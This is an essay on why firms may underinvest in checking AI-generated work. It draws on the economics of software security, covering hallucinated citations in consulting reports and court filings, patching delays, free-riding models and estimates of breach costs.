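# Why markets may underinvest in verifying AI output: what the economics of software security suggests

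## What does it mean to buy too little checking?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write computer code, consultants' reports, court filings and official decisions faster than people can check them. Checking takes time and money, and the firm that decides how much to spend on it is often not the one that loses when the work is wrong. Software security has long had a similar problem. Vendors left flaws in use that they knew about and could have fixed, largely because the losses fell on other people. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that trouble should be expected wherever the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers when the protection fails.

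### What counts as checking

Here, verification and checking both mean spending resources to find out whether a piece of work is right before someone relies on it. This includes review, testing, re-derivation, audit and proof, but not tidying the prose, which doesn't show whether the work is right.

Suppose a programmer at a bank asks an AI system for a routine that calculates interest on late payments. A colleague can read the routine line by line. The programmer can also run it on accounts where she already knows the interest owed, including awkward cases such as a payment due on 29 February. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that the software meets a written specification, is a more expensive option.

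*The Economics of Information Security*, by Anderson and Moore, gives a reason to care about checking code in particular. It describes a model by the economist Hal Varian in which one careless programmer can introduce a flaw, so a system becomes less reliable as more programmers join. Testing depends on everyone's combined effort, so adding testers makes the system more reliable. But in the model, the party with the most to gain relative to its cost does the testing, and everyone else free-rides.

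A consultant's report needs a different kind of check. In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report that it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte $290,000 to write. The report contained references to academic papers that do not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Checking it would have meant looking up each reference and opening the judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, caught the problem when he read that a law professor there had written a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He noticed it instantly because he knew the field. But he read the report after publication, so his discovery was not verification in the sense used here.

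Other firms have had similar trouble to Deloitte's. In June 2026 KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). In November Accenture was accused of publishing a paper with as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies (Cawley, 2026, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*).

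Checking a legal filing means checking each authority it cites. Under a 2026 change to Florida's court rules, filers verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited" (quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). The second test takes much more work than the first. In a Delaware fee dispute, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the plaintiffs' lawyer used an AI tool to revise a brief and filed it without verifying the citations. One citation was to a real decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for a principle about the financial stakes of company fiduciaries. The decision concerns the use of company money for private benefit and, as the judge, Lori Will (2026), pointed out, does not contain that principle. Someone had to read the decision to catch the error, because looking it up would only have confirmed that the case existed.

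Will wrote that using AI for filings is "not inherently problematic", provided the lawyer carefully verifies the output, and that the lawyer cannot pass that duty to a paralegal. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the lawyer had left the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal. He also chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, so ignorance of the technology does not explain the lapse.

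The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material in filings. It held 1,398 cases in early May 2026, and the company Vaquill reported 2,184 by 10 October. The database includes only cases in which somebody noticed the problem, so the count doesn't measure the error rate or how many false citations went unnoticed.

### Who makes the work and who loses by it

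Four parties matter to this question. The developer builds and supplies the AI model. The deployer is the firm or professional that uses the model to produce work for a buyer. The buyer pays for the work and relies on it. A third party is anyone else an error can hurt.

In the Australian case, the developer was OpenAI, whose models Deloitte used through Microsoft's Azure service. Deloitte was the deployer, the employment department was the buyer, and jobseekers were the third parties. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* explains that the department had commissioned the report to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The false footnotes may never have cost them any money, but a false finding in the same report could have, and they had no say in how carefully Deloitte checked it.

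Sometimes the work has no buyer in the ordinary sense. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, admitted putting AI-invented cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal. The person facing extradition had the most to lose from a mistake. The errors were discovered before the hearing and did not affect the judgment.

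### How much checking is enough

The right amount of checking is the point at which one more check costs as much as the loss it prevents, counting everyone's loss and not only the deployer's. Checking until no errors are left would be too much, because every check costs money and each further round finds fewer errors.

An example with invented numbers makes this concrete. A check costs $20. Of the outputs, 2% are wrong, and a check catches 90% of the errors. An error that gets through costs $5,000 in total, spread over everyone it hurts. On average, then, a check prevents

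0.02 × 0.90 × $5,000 = $90

of loss. It costs $20, so society comes out $70 ahead on every output checked.

Now take 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are wrong. Checking all 1,000 costs $20,000 and catches 18 errors that would have cost $90,000. A second round, just as good as the first, would cost another $20,000 but catch an average of 1.8 of the remaining two errors, saving $9,000, so it isn't worth buying. The right amount of checking in this example therefore leaves two wrong outputs in every thousand, and those two errors don't show that anyone was careless.

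The deployer does a different sum, because it counts only its own losses. The fraction of the total loss that falls on the party who could have prevented the fault is the internalised share. If the deployer bears the whole $5,000, it sees the full $90 of benefit and buys the check. If it bears a tenth, the check saves it $9 and costs it $20, and it does not buy. The break-even point is the cost of the check divided by the loss the check prevents:

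$20 ÷ $90 ≈ 22%

Deployers buy too little checking when they skip checks that cost less than the losses they would prevent. In this example, the deployer skips the check if it bears less than about 22% of the loss. At a share of 10%, skipping saves the deployer $11 on each output and costs everyone else $81. The results of formal models of AI verification also depend on the share of the loss that the deployer bears.

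As AI systems become more reliable, a deployer must bear a larger share of the loss from errors before checking is worth buying. Suppose the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% and nothing else changes. A check now prevents $22.50 of loss. That is still worth the $20 it costs society, but a deployer will buy the check only if it bears at least 89% of the loss. At an error rate of 0.4%, a check prevents only $18 of loss, so nobody should buy it. For some fairly reliable systems, then, checking is worthwhile but almost no deployer has a reason to do it. Real error rates vary a great deal by task. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which leading legal research tools invented material 17% to 33% of the time, though current systems may do better.

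The $5,000 is the hardest number to estimate because it is an average over errors that do great damage and errors that do none. The invented extradition authorities changed nothing, and Deloitte maintained that its corrections did not affect the report's findings, though it had an interest in that conclusion. A firm can easily underestimate the average because most of the errors it sees will have been harmless.

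Part of the deployer's own share is easier to observe. Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its fee, though an Australian senator, Barbara Pocock, argued that it should refund all of it. The court fined the Delaware lawyer $2,500 and did not penalize his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. Meanwhile, the opposing lawyers had found the false citations and written to the court about them, then written again because the corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law.

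### Why the price does not fix it

The buyer might solve the problem by paying the deployer to check. If the deployer bears 10% of the invented $5,000 loss, the buyer 30% and third parties 60%, a check saves them $9, $27 and $54 respectively. The deployer needs another $11 to justify the check, and the buyer would pay up to $27 for it, so any extra charge between those amounts leaves both better off. If they can agree on a charge, it is their joint share of the loss, rather than the deployer's alone, that has to exceed 22%, and here it is 40%.

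The $54 is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. Anderson and Moore compare insecure computers to air pollution and traffic jams, because the people who connect them to the internet do not bear the full consequences. Varian's example, as Anderson retells it, is a computer owner who would happily spend $100 on software to protect his own machine but not even $1 to stop attackers using it against Amazon or Microsoft. When most of the loss falls on outsiders, the bargain fails even between a well-informed buyer and an honest deployer. If the buyer's share in the example were cut to 5%, a $20 check would save the two of them only $13.50 together.

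The bargain can also fail because the buyer cannot watch the deployer work. This creates moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. A driver with full insurance, for example, may drive less carefully, and the insurer cannot see it. Anderson and Moore found moral hazard in banking too. American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could mostly refuse refunds by insisting that their systems were secure. The British banks spent more on security but still suffered more fraud, which Anderson and Moore attribute to staff becoming careless because they knew that complaints would not be taken seriously. Similarly, a deployer that has charged the buyer for a check can keep the money and skip the check.

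Buyers who expect this will stop paying for quality. The result is what the economist George Akerlof called a market for lemons, in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad, so they will not pay for good ones and sellers stop supplying them. In Anderson's version, a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the lemons, worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which, but buyers do not. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come to market. When buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000. The good cars stay unsold, even though some people would pay $3,000 for one if they could recognise it.

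AI work fits this story, except that a deployer that has skipped the check does not know which of its outputs are wrong. It does know whether it checked, and the buyer does not. Anderson and Moore make a similar point about software, where often even the vendor cannot tell how secure its product is. The effect on price is the same whether or not the seller knows the quality, because buyers will not pay extra for quality they cannot measure.

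Real markets have defences against this, such as warranties, inspections and sellers' concern for their reputation, and economists disagree about how far even the used-car market follows the pattern. Reputation may be a weaker defence in consulting than one would expect. Anderson says managers often buy products they know to be poor from big-name suppliers because this makes them less likely to lose their jobs if things go wrong. Similarly, a famous consulting firm's name on a report may protect the official who commissioned it better than it protects anyone who relies on it.

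### The comparison with software flaws

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, for example to read files that should be private. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. Anderson guessed that perhaps 1% of the bugs in a large system such as Windows 2000 were critical to security.

A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw. The vendor must release the patch and the user must install it, so the flaw can remain in the user's software even after the patch exists.

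Disclosure means telling the public, not only the vendor, that a fault exists. It lets users protect themselves and embarrasses the vendor into acting, but it also helps attackers find the fault.

The Deloitte affair has rough counterparts to all of these. The invented references were the flaw, the revised report was the patch, and Rudge's alert to the press was the disclosure. Known software flaws persisted because the people who could fix them bore too little of the loss and buyers could not judge the quality of what they were buying. It is an open question whether AI work follows the same pattern, with deployers leaving out checks that are plainly worth their cost.

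## Why did known software flaws stay unfixed?

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publishes a list of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers are already using. Organisations have more reason to fix these flaws than any others. Yet they fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to the *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), from Verizon's annual study of data breaches. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. These figures cover more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Software flaws also became the most common way into a victim's systems, at 31% of breaches, up from 20%.

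*Upgraded software and embedded improvements* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2023) tracked more than 150,000 medium and large US organisations from 2000 to 2018. All of them ran their websites on Apache, a program that volunteers write. About 76% of the organisations with severe flaws had still not installed the fix six months after its release. *Software Vulnerability Management* (NBER, 2024), a summary of later work by the same economists, reports that in an average month 57% were running a version with a severe flaw when a safe version was available. Price can't explain the delay, because Apache's updates are free.

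### Why vendors ship first and fix later

Anderson points to three features of software markets that tend to produce one dominant firm. A product is worth more to each user when more people use it. The first copy may cost millions to make, while later copies cost almost nothing. And once customers have built their work around a product, switching to another is expensive. A vendor that releases a flawed product early can therefore beat one that releases a sound product late. Anderson quotes what people called the Microsoft philosophy, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He considers this approach perfectly rational in many such markets, though cynics blamed it on Bill Gates's character.

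A vendor in this race also needs other companies to write programs for its platform, and strict security makes that work harder. Anderson uses this to explain why Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support, and why application developers could easily bypass the access controls in Windows NT. Moore and Anderson (2011) write in *Economics and Internet Security* that platform vendors usually add security only after they have won the market. By then their customers find it costly to leave.

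Vendors are also tempted to release flawed software because they can patch it later. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled a vendor that chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. The vendor pays to write a patch once, however many customers need it. A $50,000 patch costs $50 per customer for a vendor with 1,000 customers and 5 cents per customer for a vendor with a million. In a bigger market, it is therefore more profitable to release early with more bugs and repair them later.

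In *Sell First, Fix Later*, a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, because customers would gain from having the product sooner. When two vendors compete, the one with the more valuable product releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, and spends more on patching. Customers can be better off as a result, so a buggy first version is weak evidence of a market failure.

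A vendor pays once to write a patch, but its users pay to install it on every machine. *Market Segmentation and Software Security* (August, Dao and Kim, 2018) cites studies that estimate the cost of patching at around $1,000 per server, mostly for the labor of testing and installing the patch. At that rate, users with 10,000 servers between them would spend $10 million installing a patch that cost the vendor $50,000. The vendor has little reason to count that $10 million when it compares the cost of finding a flaw before release with the cost of patching it later. Buyers could in principle insist on a lower price to compensate, but they can't tell in advance how many patches a product will need.

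### Why users leave patches uninstalled

Users who skip a patch save themselves trouble but put other people at risk, because a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spreads through unpatched machines. According to Government Technology, too few people had installed the relevant patch when the Code Red worm reached homes, companies and the White House website, less than a month after the patch came out. In the model in *Network Software Security and User Incentives* (Tunca, 2004), users settle into two groups, those who patch and those who don't. As more users patch, worms have fewer machines to spread through, so the remaining users have less reason to patch.

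To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose patching costs every firm $1,000. An unpatched firm's chance of being attacked equals the fraction of firms that are unpatched. The loss from an attack varies evenly across firms, from nothing to $10,000. The firms will settle at about 32% unpatched. At that point, a firm with $3,162 to lose faces an expected loss of 0.316 × $3,162, or about $1,000, which equals the cost of patching. Only firms with more to lose patch, which leaves the other 32% unpatched.

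A planner who wanted the lowest total cost for all the firms would still leave 26% unpatched. The average firm would then bear $828 in patching costs and losses, compared with $842 when the firms decide for themselves. The harm that unpatched firms do to each other therefore comes to only $14 per firm here. Forcing every firm to patch would cost each one $1,000, which is worse than letting them decide. Tunca and his co-author Terrence August likewise concluded that mandatory patching generally doesn't help. Where both the security risk and the cost of patching are high, *Network Software Security and User Incentives* favours paying users a rebate to patch.

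The result changes if each attack also costs customers and other third parties nine times what it costs the firm, so that the firm bears only 10% of the total loss. Firms still weigh only their own losses, so 32% of them stay unpatched, as before, and the average cost per firm, including the harm to outsiders, is $2,265. Society would be best off with only 8% unpatched, and even compulsory patching, at $1,000 per firm, would cost less than half as much as the firms' own choices. In this example, harm to outsiders explains far more of the underinvestment than harm among the users themselves.

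### Two months at Equifax

Equifax is an American credit bureau, which keeps records on how people borrow and repay. In 2017 hackers broke in through a flaw in the software behind its website and exposed the private information of more than 143 million people. Murciano-Goroff and colleagues note that a patch had been available for two months.

By then the software's developers had released the patch, but only Equifax could install it on its own systems. The people in its files, who were the third parties in the example above, could do nothing. They could not know that the patch was missing or take their business elsewhere, and most had never chosen to deal with Equifax, because credit bureaus get their information from lenders. Equifax did pay a large bill after the breach, so its share of the loss was well above zero.

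Releasing a patch also made those two months more dangerous, because attackers could learn from it where the flaw was and immediately exploit that flaw against anyone who was slow to update.

Another flaw, in Microsoft Windows, had a similar history that spring. Microsoft released the patch on 14 March 2017. Two months later the WannaCry attack, which locked up files and demanded a ransom, struck more than 200,000 unpatched computers in over 150 countries. Britain's National Health Service cancelled thousands of operations, so the delay in patching affected patients who had no part in it. A month later, despite worldwide news coverage, enough machines were still unpatched for an attack called NotPetya to spread through the same flaw. It halted the shipping company Maersk's operations at 76 port terminals and cost Maersk $200 million to $300 million, according to August and colleagues.

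The Maersk case fits the incentive account less well, because Maersk itself bore the loss of $200 million or more. If the company had been saving on security, it had probably misjudged its own risk.

### When several parties protect one system

Equifax alone controlled the machines that needed the patch, but a system's safety often depends on several parties. The careless programmer and the free-riding testers described earlier come from a model with three cases, which Varian explains in *System Reliability and Free Riding* using the walls of a city. In the total-effort case, which the testers illustrate, the city's safety depends on the sum of all the builders' work. In the weakest-link case, which the programmer illustrates, it depends on the lowest point of the wall. In the best-shot case, there are several walls and only the highest matters. Moore and Anderson suggest the work of a security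 architect as an example of this last case.

Suppose two firms rely on the same system. If the system survives the year, firm A gains $100 and firm B gains $60. A unit of effort costs either firm $11. With no effort, the system is sure to fail. One unit gives it a 40% chance of surviving, and the next four raise that chance to 65%, 80%, 90% and 95%. Acting alone, A would buy three units, because the third is worth $15 to it and the fourth only $10. B would buy two, because the third is worth only $9 to it.

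| How efforts combine | What the firms do | Chance of survival | What would be best for the pair | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | A buys 3 units, B buys none | 80% | 4 units between them | 90% |
| Best shot | A buys 3 units, B buys none | 80% | 4 units from one firm | 90% |
| Weakest link | Each buys 2 units | 65% | 3 units each | 80% |

When security depends on the firms' total effort, a fourth unit would be worth $16 to the two firms together and cost $11, but neither will buy it alone. B buys nothing, because A has already bought more than B would have. Varian treats the best-shot case as equivalent, though with these numbers the firms could also get stuck with B buying two units and A none.

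In the weakest-link case, one firm's effort counts only if the other matches it. A third unit of effort from each would cost $22 in total and be worth $24 to the pair. B stops at two units because the third would cost it $11 and bring it only $9, and A then has no reason to go further. If each firm expects the other to do nothing, neither will do anything.

Whether parties who share a system put in too little effort depends on how their efforts combine. Varian shows that if the parties have identical costs and benefits, there is no shortfall when security depends on the lowest effort (the weakest-link case), however many parties there are. Each party's effort is useless unless the others match it, so no one can free-ride. When security depends on the sum of their efforts, the shortfall grows as more parties join, because the ideal amount of effort rises while the actual amount stays the same.

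Many systems combine parties with very different stakes. Verizon found that 48% of breaches involved a third party such as a supplier. A bank may have far more to lose from a breach than the small firm that runs its payroll. If the payroll system is the weakest link, the bank can't make up for a careless supplier by improving security on its own machines.

### Why a careful firm might wait for an attack

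A firm that bears the whole loss and shares its system with nobody may still leave flaws unfixed, because it doesn't know which ones matter. Anderson illustrates this with a product that has a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but the chance that they include the attacker's bug is 1%. Anderson says the defender finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance, but his assumptions imply the lower figures, which make his point stronger.

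Moore and Anderson describe a 2009 model by Rainer Böhme and Moore that starts from this kind of uncertainty. One defender protects an asset against several threats. It knows what blocking each threat would cost, but has only a rough idea of which attack is cheapest for the attacker. In each round the defender decides what to block, and the attacker then uses the cheapest route still open, if that is profitable. If the defender can invest only once, some uncertainty leads it to block more threats as a precaution, but too much leads it to block none, because it can't tell where the money would help. If it can invest again later, it may do best to block little at first, let the attacker reveal the weak point and then fix that.

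Say a firm has ten possible security holes, each costing $10,000 to close, and a successful attack costs it $40,000. Only one of the holes is worth an attacker's time, but the firm doesn't know which. Closing all ten would cost $100,000, while waiting for the attack and then closing the right hole would cost $50,000. If the firm knew which hole to close, it would spend $10,000.

British banks had a similar problem when they introduced payment cards that required a PIN. The cards reduced fraud in shops, as the banks had expected, but fraudsters could easily clone them and use the clones in cash machines abroad. Losses on purchases made without the card present were also much higher than the banks had forecast, and many banks then issued devices to check PINs for those purchases too.

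Moore and Anderson conclude that uncertainty can explain underinvestment as powerfully as externalities can. It is less clear whether underinvestment caused by uncertainty is a market failure in the same sense. A planner who knew no more than the firm with ten holes would also have waited. Making the firm pay for more of the harm would help only if it had ignored harm to outsiders; otherwise, the problem is that it lacks information.

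CISA's list supplies some of that information by showing every organisation which flaws attackers are using. The waiting model can therefore explain why organisations leave a flaw alone before CISA lists it, and there is some evidence that they do. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analysed repair records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon, which count one flaw on one machine as an instance. In 2025 organisations fixed only 12.1% of instances before the flaw was listed. The model is much less help in explaining why a flaw stays open for months after listing. The organisation might still doubt that attackers will target it, but it can no longer say that it doesn't know which flaws to fix first.

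### Too many patches and too few people

Verizon's researchers offer a simpler explanation for the slow repairs: there are "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time for patching all of them". The median organisation had 16 known exploited vulnerabilities to deal with in 2025, up from 11, and each can be present on thousands of machines.

Abbasi's figures support this account of the decline in 2025 and give little sign that the industry had stopped caring. The number of instances rose by 78% in a year, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. After four weeks 35% were still open, compared with 27% the year before, so organisations fixed roughly 60% more instances within four weeks than in 2024 but still fell behind. The median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days, which is a different measure from Verizon's 43 days for a full fix.

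There may also be a limit to how fast any organisation can fix flaws. Tod Beardsley of the security company runZero, who used to run a vulnerability response section at CISA, quotes Verizon's suggestion that the data show a "speed of light" for repairs. Even at their best, organisations fix only 30% to 40% of instances in the first week. That rate "barely moved" in three years of new tools and mandates, according to a passage from Verizon's report quoted by Zafran. Qualys, runZero and Zafran sell products to companies struggling with this problem, so they have an interest in describing it as one that more staff can't solve, though the underlying observation is Verizon's.

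Some delay is also sensible, because patches can do damage. August and colleagues mention Microsoft patches that crashed users' computers, and the cryptocurrency exchange QuadrigaCX, which lost $14 million after its testing missed an incompatibility between a software update and its system for transferring funds. A firm that spends two weeks testing a patch on spare machines may be making the right decision for everyone, even if an attacker gets in during that time.

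In the Apache record, organisations responded to the effort that updating took, as they would if they were weighing it against the risk. Those that rented their servers from a cloud company, which usually helps with updates, were 11% to 20% less likely to have a severe flaw that they could have fixed. Organisations were also slower to install updates that came bundled with new features.

A shortage of time does not easily explain why three-quarters of organisations left severe flaws open for half a year, long before the rush of 2025. Testing a patch does not take six months, and although administrators had other software to look after, Apache released only 115 updates in the whole period, or about six a year. The organisations with the most obvious reasons to hurry were not consistently better at patching. Busy websites were more likely to have fixable severe flaws, and a recent data breach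 in an organisation's own state or industry made no consistent difference.

Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2024), in *Navigating Software Vulnerabilities*, found that observable characteristics explained little of the variation in updating between organisations. In an earlier paper, they attribute most of it to lasting differences in approach. Some organisations update routinely and others hardly ever do, and news of a severe flaw does not prompt all of them to update. This looks more like inattention than a separate calculation for each patch.

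Weak incentives may themselves cause inattention and understaffing. A company chooses how many people to employ on patching and whether to move to a cloud service, and it has less reason to spend money on either if others will bear most of the loss from a breach. The Apache data can't settle this, because an organisation's sector, web traffic and hosting arrangements are poor indicators of how much of that loss it would bear. Limited capacity is a much better explanation for the sudden slip in 2025, when the work grew faster than any firm could reasonably have hired, than for the eighteen years in which most organisations ignored a free update.

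## What does a breach cost the firm that could have prevented it?

A firm that bears little of the loss from a flaw has little reason to fix it. Software vendors and breached firms lose money in different ways. Researchers have measured vendors' losses through share prices, and breached firms' losses mostly through public reports, surveys and insurance claims.

### What a flaw costs the vendor

A vendor rarely compensates customers for the harm a flaw does, because the licence they accept when they install the software limits its liability. It can still lose their goodwill and their future business. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, write the vendor's cost as

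cost to vendor = cost of writing the patch + λ × cost to users

Here λ is the share of the loss that the vendor bears, through lost sales or a damaged reputation. Nobody can observe λ directly, so Telang and Wattal looked at how a vendor's stock price moved when a flaw was disclosed. If investors expect the flaw to cost the vendor money, the price should fall.

They collected 146 announcements about 18 listed vendors, published between January 1999 and May 2004. The announcements came from newspapers, newswires, a technology news site and CERT, an American centre that publishes warnings about flaws. They dropped any announcement that coincided with other big news about the vendor, such as a merger.

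This method, called an event study, requires an estimate of how the shares would have moved without the announcement. For each announcement, Telang and Wattal measured how the vendor's shares usually moved with the NASDAQ index over 160 trading days ending about three weeks earlier. Suppose the shares normally rise 1.2% when the index rises 1%. If the index rises 1% on the day of the announcement and the shares rise only 0.57%, Telang and Wattal would attribute the difference of 0.63 percentage points to the flaw.

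The vendor's market value fell by an average of 0.63%, or about $860 million, per announcement of a flaw. The fall averaged 0.37% when the vendor had a patch ready and 1.49% when it did not. Some of that gap reflects other differences between the flaws, but after allowing for those, Telang and Wattal found that a missing patch added 0.83 percentage points to the fall.

Car makers lost 0.81% of their market value when they announced a recall, according to a 1985 study that Telang and Wattal use for comparison. Investors therefore punished software flaws almost as hard as car recalls, even though a car maker has to repair the cars and can be sued over injuries. Telang and Wattal conclude that liability law is not the only way to punish a vendor.

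The penalty may have been smaller than the $860 million loss suggests. A loss that large would give vendors an overwhelming reason to write better software, since the paper puts the cost of a security fix during testing at $2,000 to $9,000. But over periods longer than two trading days, the fall in share price was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The shares may have recovered, or ordinary price movements may have obscured an effect this small. The sample also leaves out flaws that never reached the press or CERT. Vendors lost least in the last year of the study, perhaps, the paper suggests, because such announcements had become commonplace. If every vendor's software has flaws, customers have little reason to switch.

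The results also suggest that a prompt patch is a vendor's cheapest protection. Having one ready removed about three-quarters of the average fall in the share price, though customers still had to do the work of installing it. This gives vendors a stronger reason to fix flaws quickly when they are about to become public than to avoid them in the first place. Telang and Wattal suggest that a vendor may do better to keep quiet about a flaw and include the fix in a later release.

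### What a breach costs the firm that was broken into

The best-known estimate for breached firms comes from Sasha Romanosky of the think tank RAND. He studied about 12,000 incidents compiled by Advisen, which supplies insurers with data on corporate losses. They included data breaches, phishing and firms' own violations of people's privacy. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) reports that a typical breach cost about $200,000, roughly what a typical firm spent on information security in a year. Most incidents cost less than 0.4% of the firm's annual revenue. The costs included investigating the breach, notifying customers, paying for credit monitoring and dealing with lawsuits.

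Businesses lose far more to fraud and theft. The study compared the 0.4% of revenue lost in a typical breach with 5% lost to fraud and 1.3% lost to shoplifting and theft by staff. The gap is even wider over time, because firms lose money to fraud every year but to a breach only when one occurs. A firm with one typical breach every ten years would lose an average of 0.04% of its revenue a year to breaches, less than a hundredth of what it loses to fraud.

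Romanosky said that firms lacked a strong incentive to spend more on security, but also that "maybe the firms are already doing the right thing". In *Are Firms and Consumers Investing Enough in Data Security?* (2019), he pointed out that even the right amount of security lets some breaches through, and argued that researchers had made little effort to test whether firms already spend the right amount. He also argued that most people whose data leaks do not seem to suffer any concrete harm. In one survey he cited, only 13% of breach victims lost money.

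The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, drew the opposite conclusion from the 2016 study. He accepted that breaches cost firms little, but saw this as a sign of market failure because the figures leave out what breaches cost other people.

The $200,000 figure can't settle this disagreement, because a firm's costs would be small whether breaches did little harm or did great harm to other people. The survey is more relevant, but even if only a minority of victims lose money, their combined losses can be large. If a breach exposes ten million people and 13% of them lose $100 each, they lose $130 million in total. Romanosky himself says that until someone measures such harm, firms will go on minimising their own costs, and lawmakers won't know whether there is an externality to correct.

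### Why the estimates disagree

In 2014 the Ponemon Institute, which surveys companies about their breaches, put the average cost of a breach at $3.5 million, according to Insurance Journal (2016). That is more than 17 times Romanosky's figure. Much of the gap arises because Ponemon's figure is a mean and Romanosky's is a median. Suppose nine breaches cost $100,000 each and a tenth costs $20 million. The median is $100,000, but the one large breach raises the mean to $2.09 million, which is more than 20 times the median and not close to the cost of any of the ten breaches.

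Most cyber incidents cost far less than the mean. In an analysis by the research firm Cyentia, described in Claims Journal (2020), the mean loss was $19 million and the median about $200,000, and three losses exceeded $1 billion. CISA's *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020) compared the main American datasets and found means from $394,000 to $19.9 million and medians from about $56,000 to almost $1.9 million. It concluded that the mean represents cyber losses poorly because a few extreme cases pull it up.

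CISA is right if the question is what a normal incident costs. But a firm setting its security budget has to allow for disastrous incidents as well as minor ones, and the mean accounts for both. In the example above, a firm that planned around the median would ignore 96% of the money lost.

The datasets also miss different things. *The drivers of cyber risk* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, used 115,415 incidents from a later version of the Advisen data. The mean loss was $2.62 million, but the study's totals imply that only about 15,000 of the incidents came with any loss figure, because firms often keep their losses private. Most incidents never become public, and those that do tend to be large, so the sample probably overstates the typical loss. However, the losses firms report may be too low, because they often omit things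 like lost productivity. None of the executives Romanosky spoke to could give a reliable figure for damage to their firm's reputation.

Some people who estimate the cost of breaches also sell security products. CISA warns that security vendors tend to exaggerate the threats their own products detect, and that they often quote national totals to encourage spending without showing that their products would reduce those totals.

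Aldasoro and colleagues compared sectors' spending on information technology and found signs of underinvestment overall, though finance and insurance spent enough. This is some evidence against Romanosky's suggestion that firms may already invest the right amount in security, but it is indirect because the data cover all technology spending, not just security.

### Have breaches become more expensive?

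Two recent estimates of the median loss differ widely. Cyentia's *IRIS 2025* (2025) reports that it has risen 15-fold, from $190,000 to almost $3 million. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) used 38,181 American insurance claims with recorded losses, for incidents from January 2019 to October 2025, and found a median of $83,000. That median rose 80%, from about $60,000 in 2019 to $110,000 in 2024, while consumer prices rose 23%, but it remained far below Cyentia's figure.

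The most likely explanation for the difference is that Cyentia and Verizon count different incidents. Cyentia says its incidents are significant ones that were publicly reported or discovered, while Verizon's data include many small firms with small problems that would never make the news. Verizon's median also leaves out about 31,500 claims on which the insurer paid nothing, typically because the loss was below the deductible, so it may be too high for insured incidents as a whole. But the claims omit any losses the policy did not cover, including damage to reputation.

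| Source | Data | Cost of one incident |
|---|---|---|
| Ponemon survey, 2014 | 314 companies in 10 countries | $3.5 million |
| RAND, 2016 | About 12,000 incidents | About $200,000 (median) |
| Cyentia analysis in Claims Journal, 2020 | Data breaches across industries | $19 million (mean), about $200,000 (median) |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, 2020 | 115,415 incidents, most without a loss figure | $2.62 million (mean) |
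| Cyentia, 2025 | Significant incidents that became known | Almost $3 million (median) |
| Verizon, 2026 | 38,181 US insurance claims | $83,000 (median) |

A third dataset suggests that insured losses are moderate even on average. RSM's *The cost of a data breach* describes a study of more than 10,300 claims from 2021 to 2025, in which financial services had the highest average cost of any industry, at $519,000.

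Romanosky's picture of the ordinary breach has therefore held up fairly well, but the worst cases have become more expensive. In Verizon's data, the threshold for the most expensive 2.5% of claims rose from about $2.4 million in 2019 to $5.1 million in 2024. Cyentia also estimates that an organisation's chance of having an incident in a given year has almost quadrupled since 2008, so a firm's expected loss has probably risen a good deal more than the cost of a typical incident.

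Breaches cost small firms a larger share of their revenue. According to Verizon, the worst 2.5% of claims cost businesses with revenue below $25 million more than 7% of annual revenue, while the same threshold for larger firms was below 2%. Aldasoro and colleagues found that a 1% increase in revenue is associated with only a 0.2% increase in the cost of an incident. At that rate, a firm with ten times the revenue of another would lose only about 60% more. A large company can therefore absorb a breach easily even if it holds data on millions of people.

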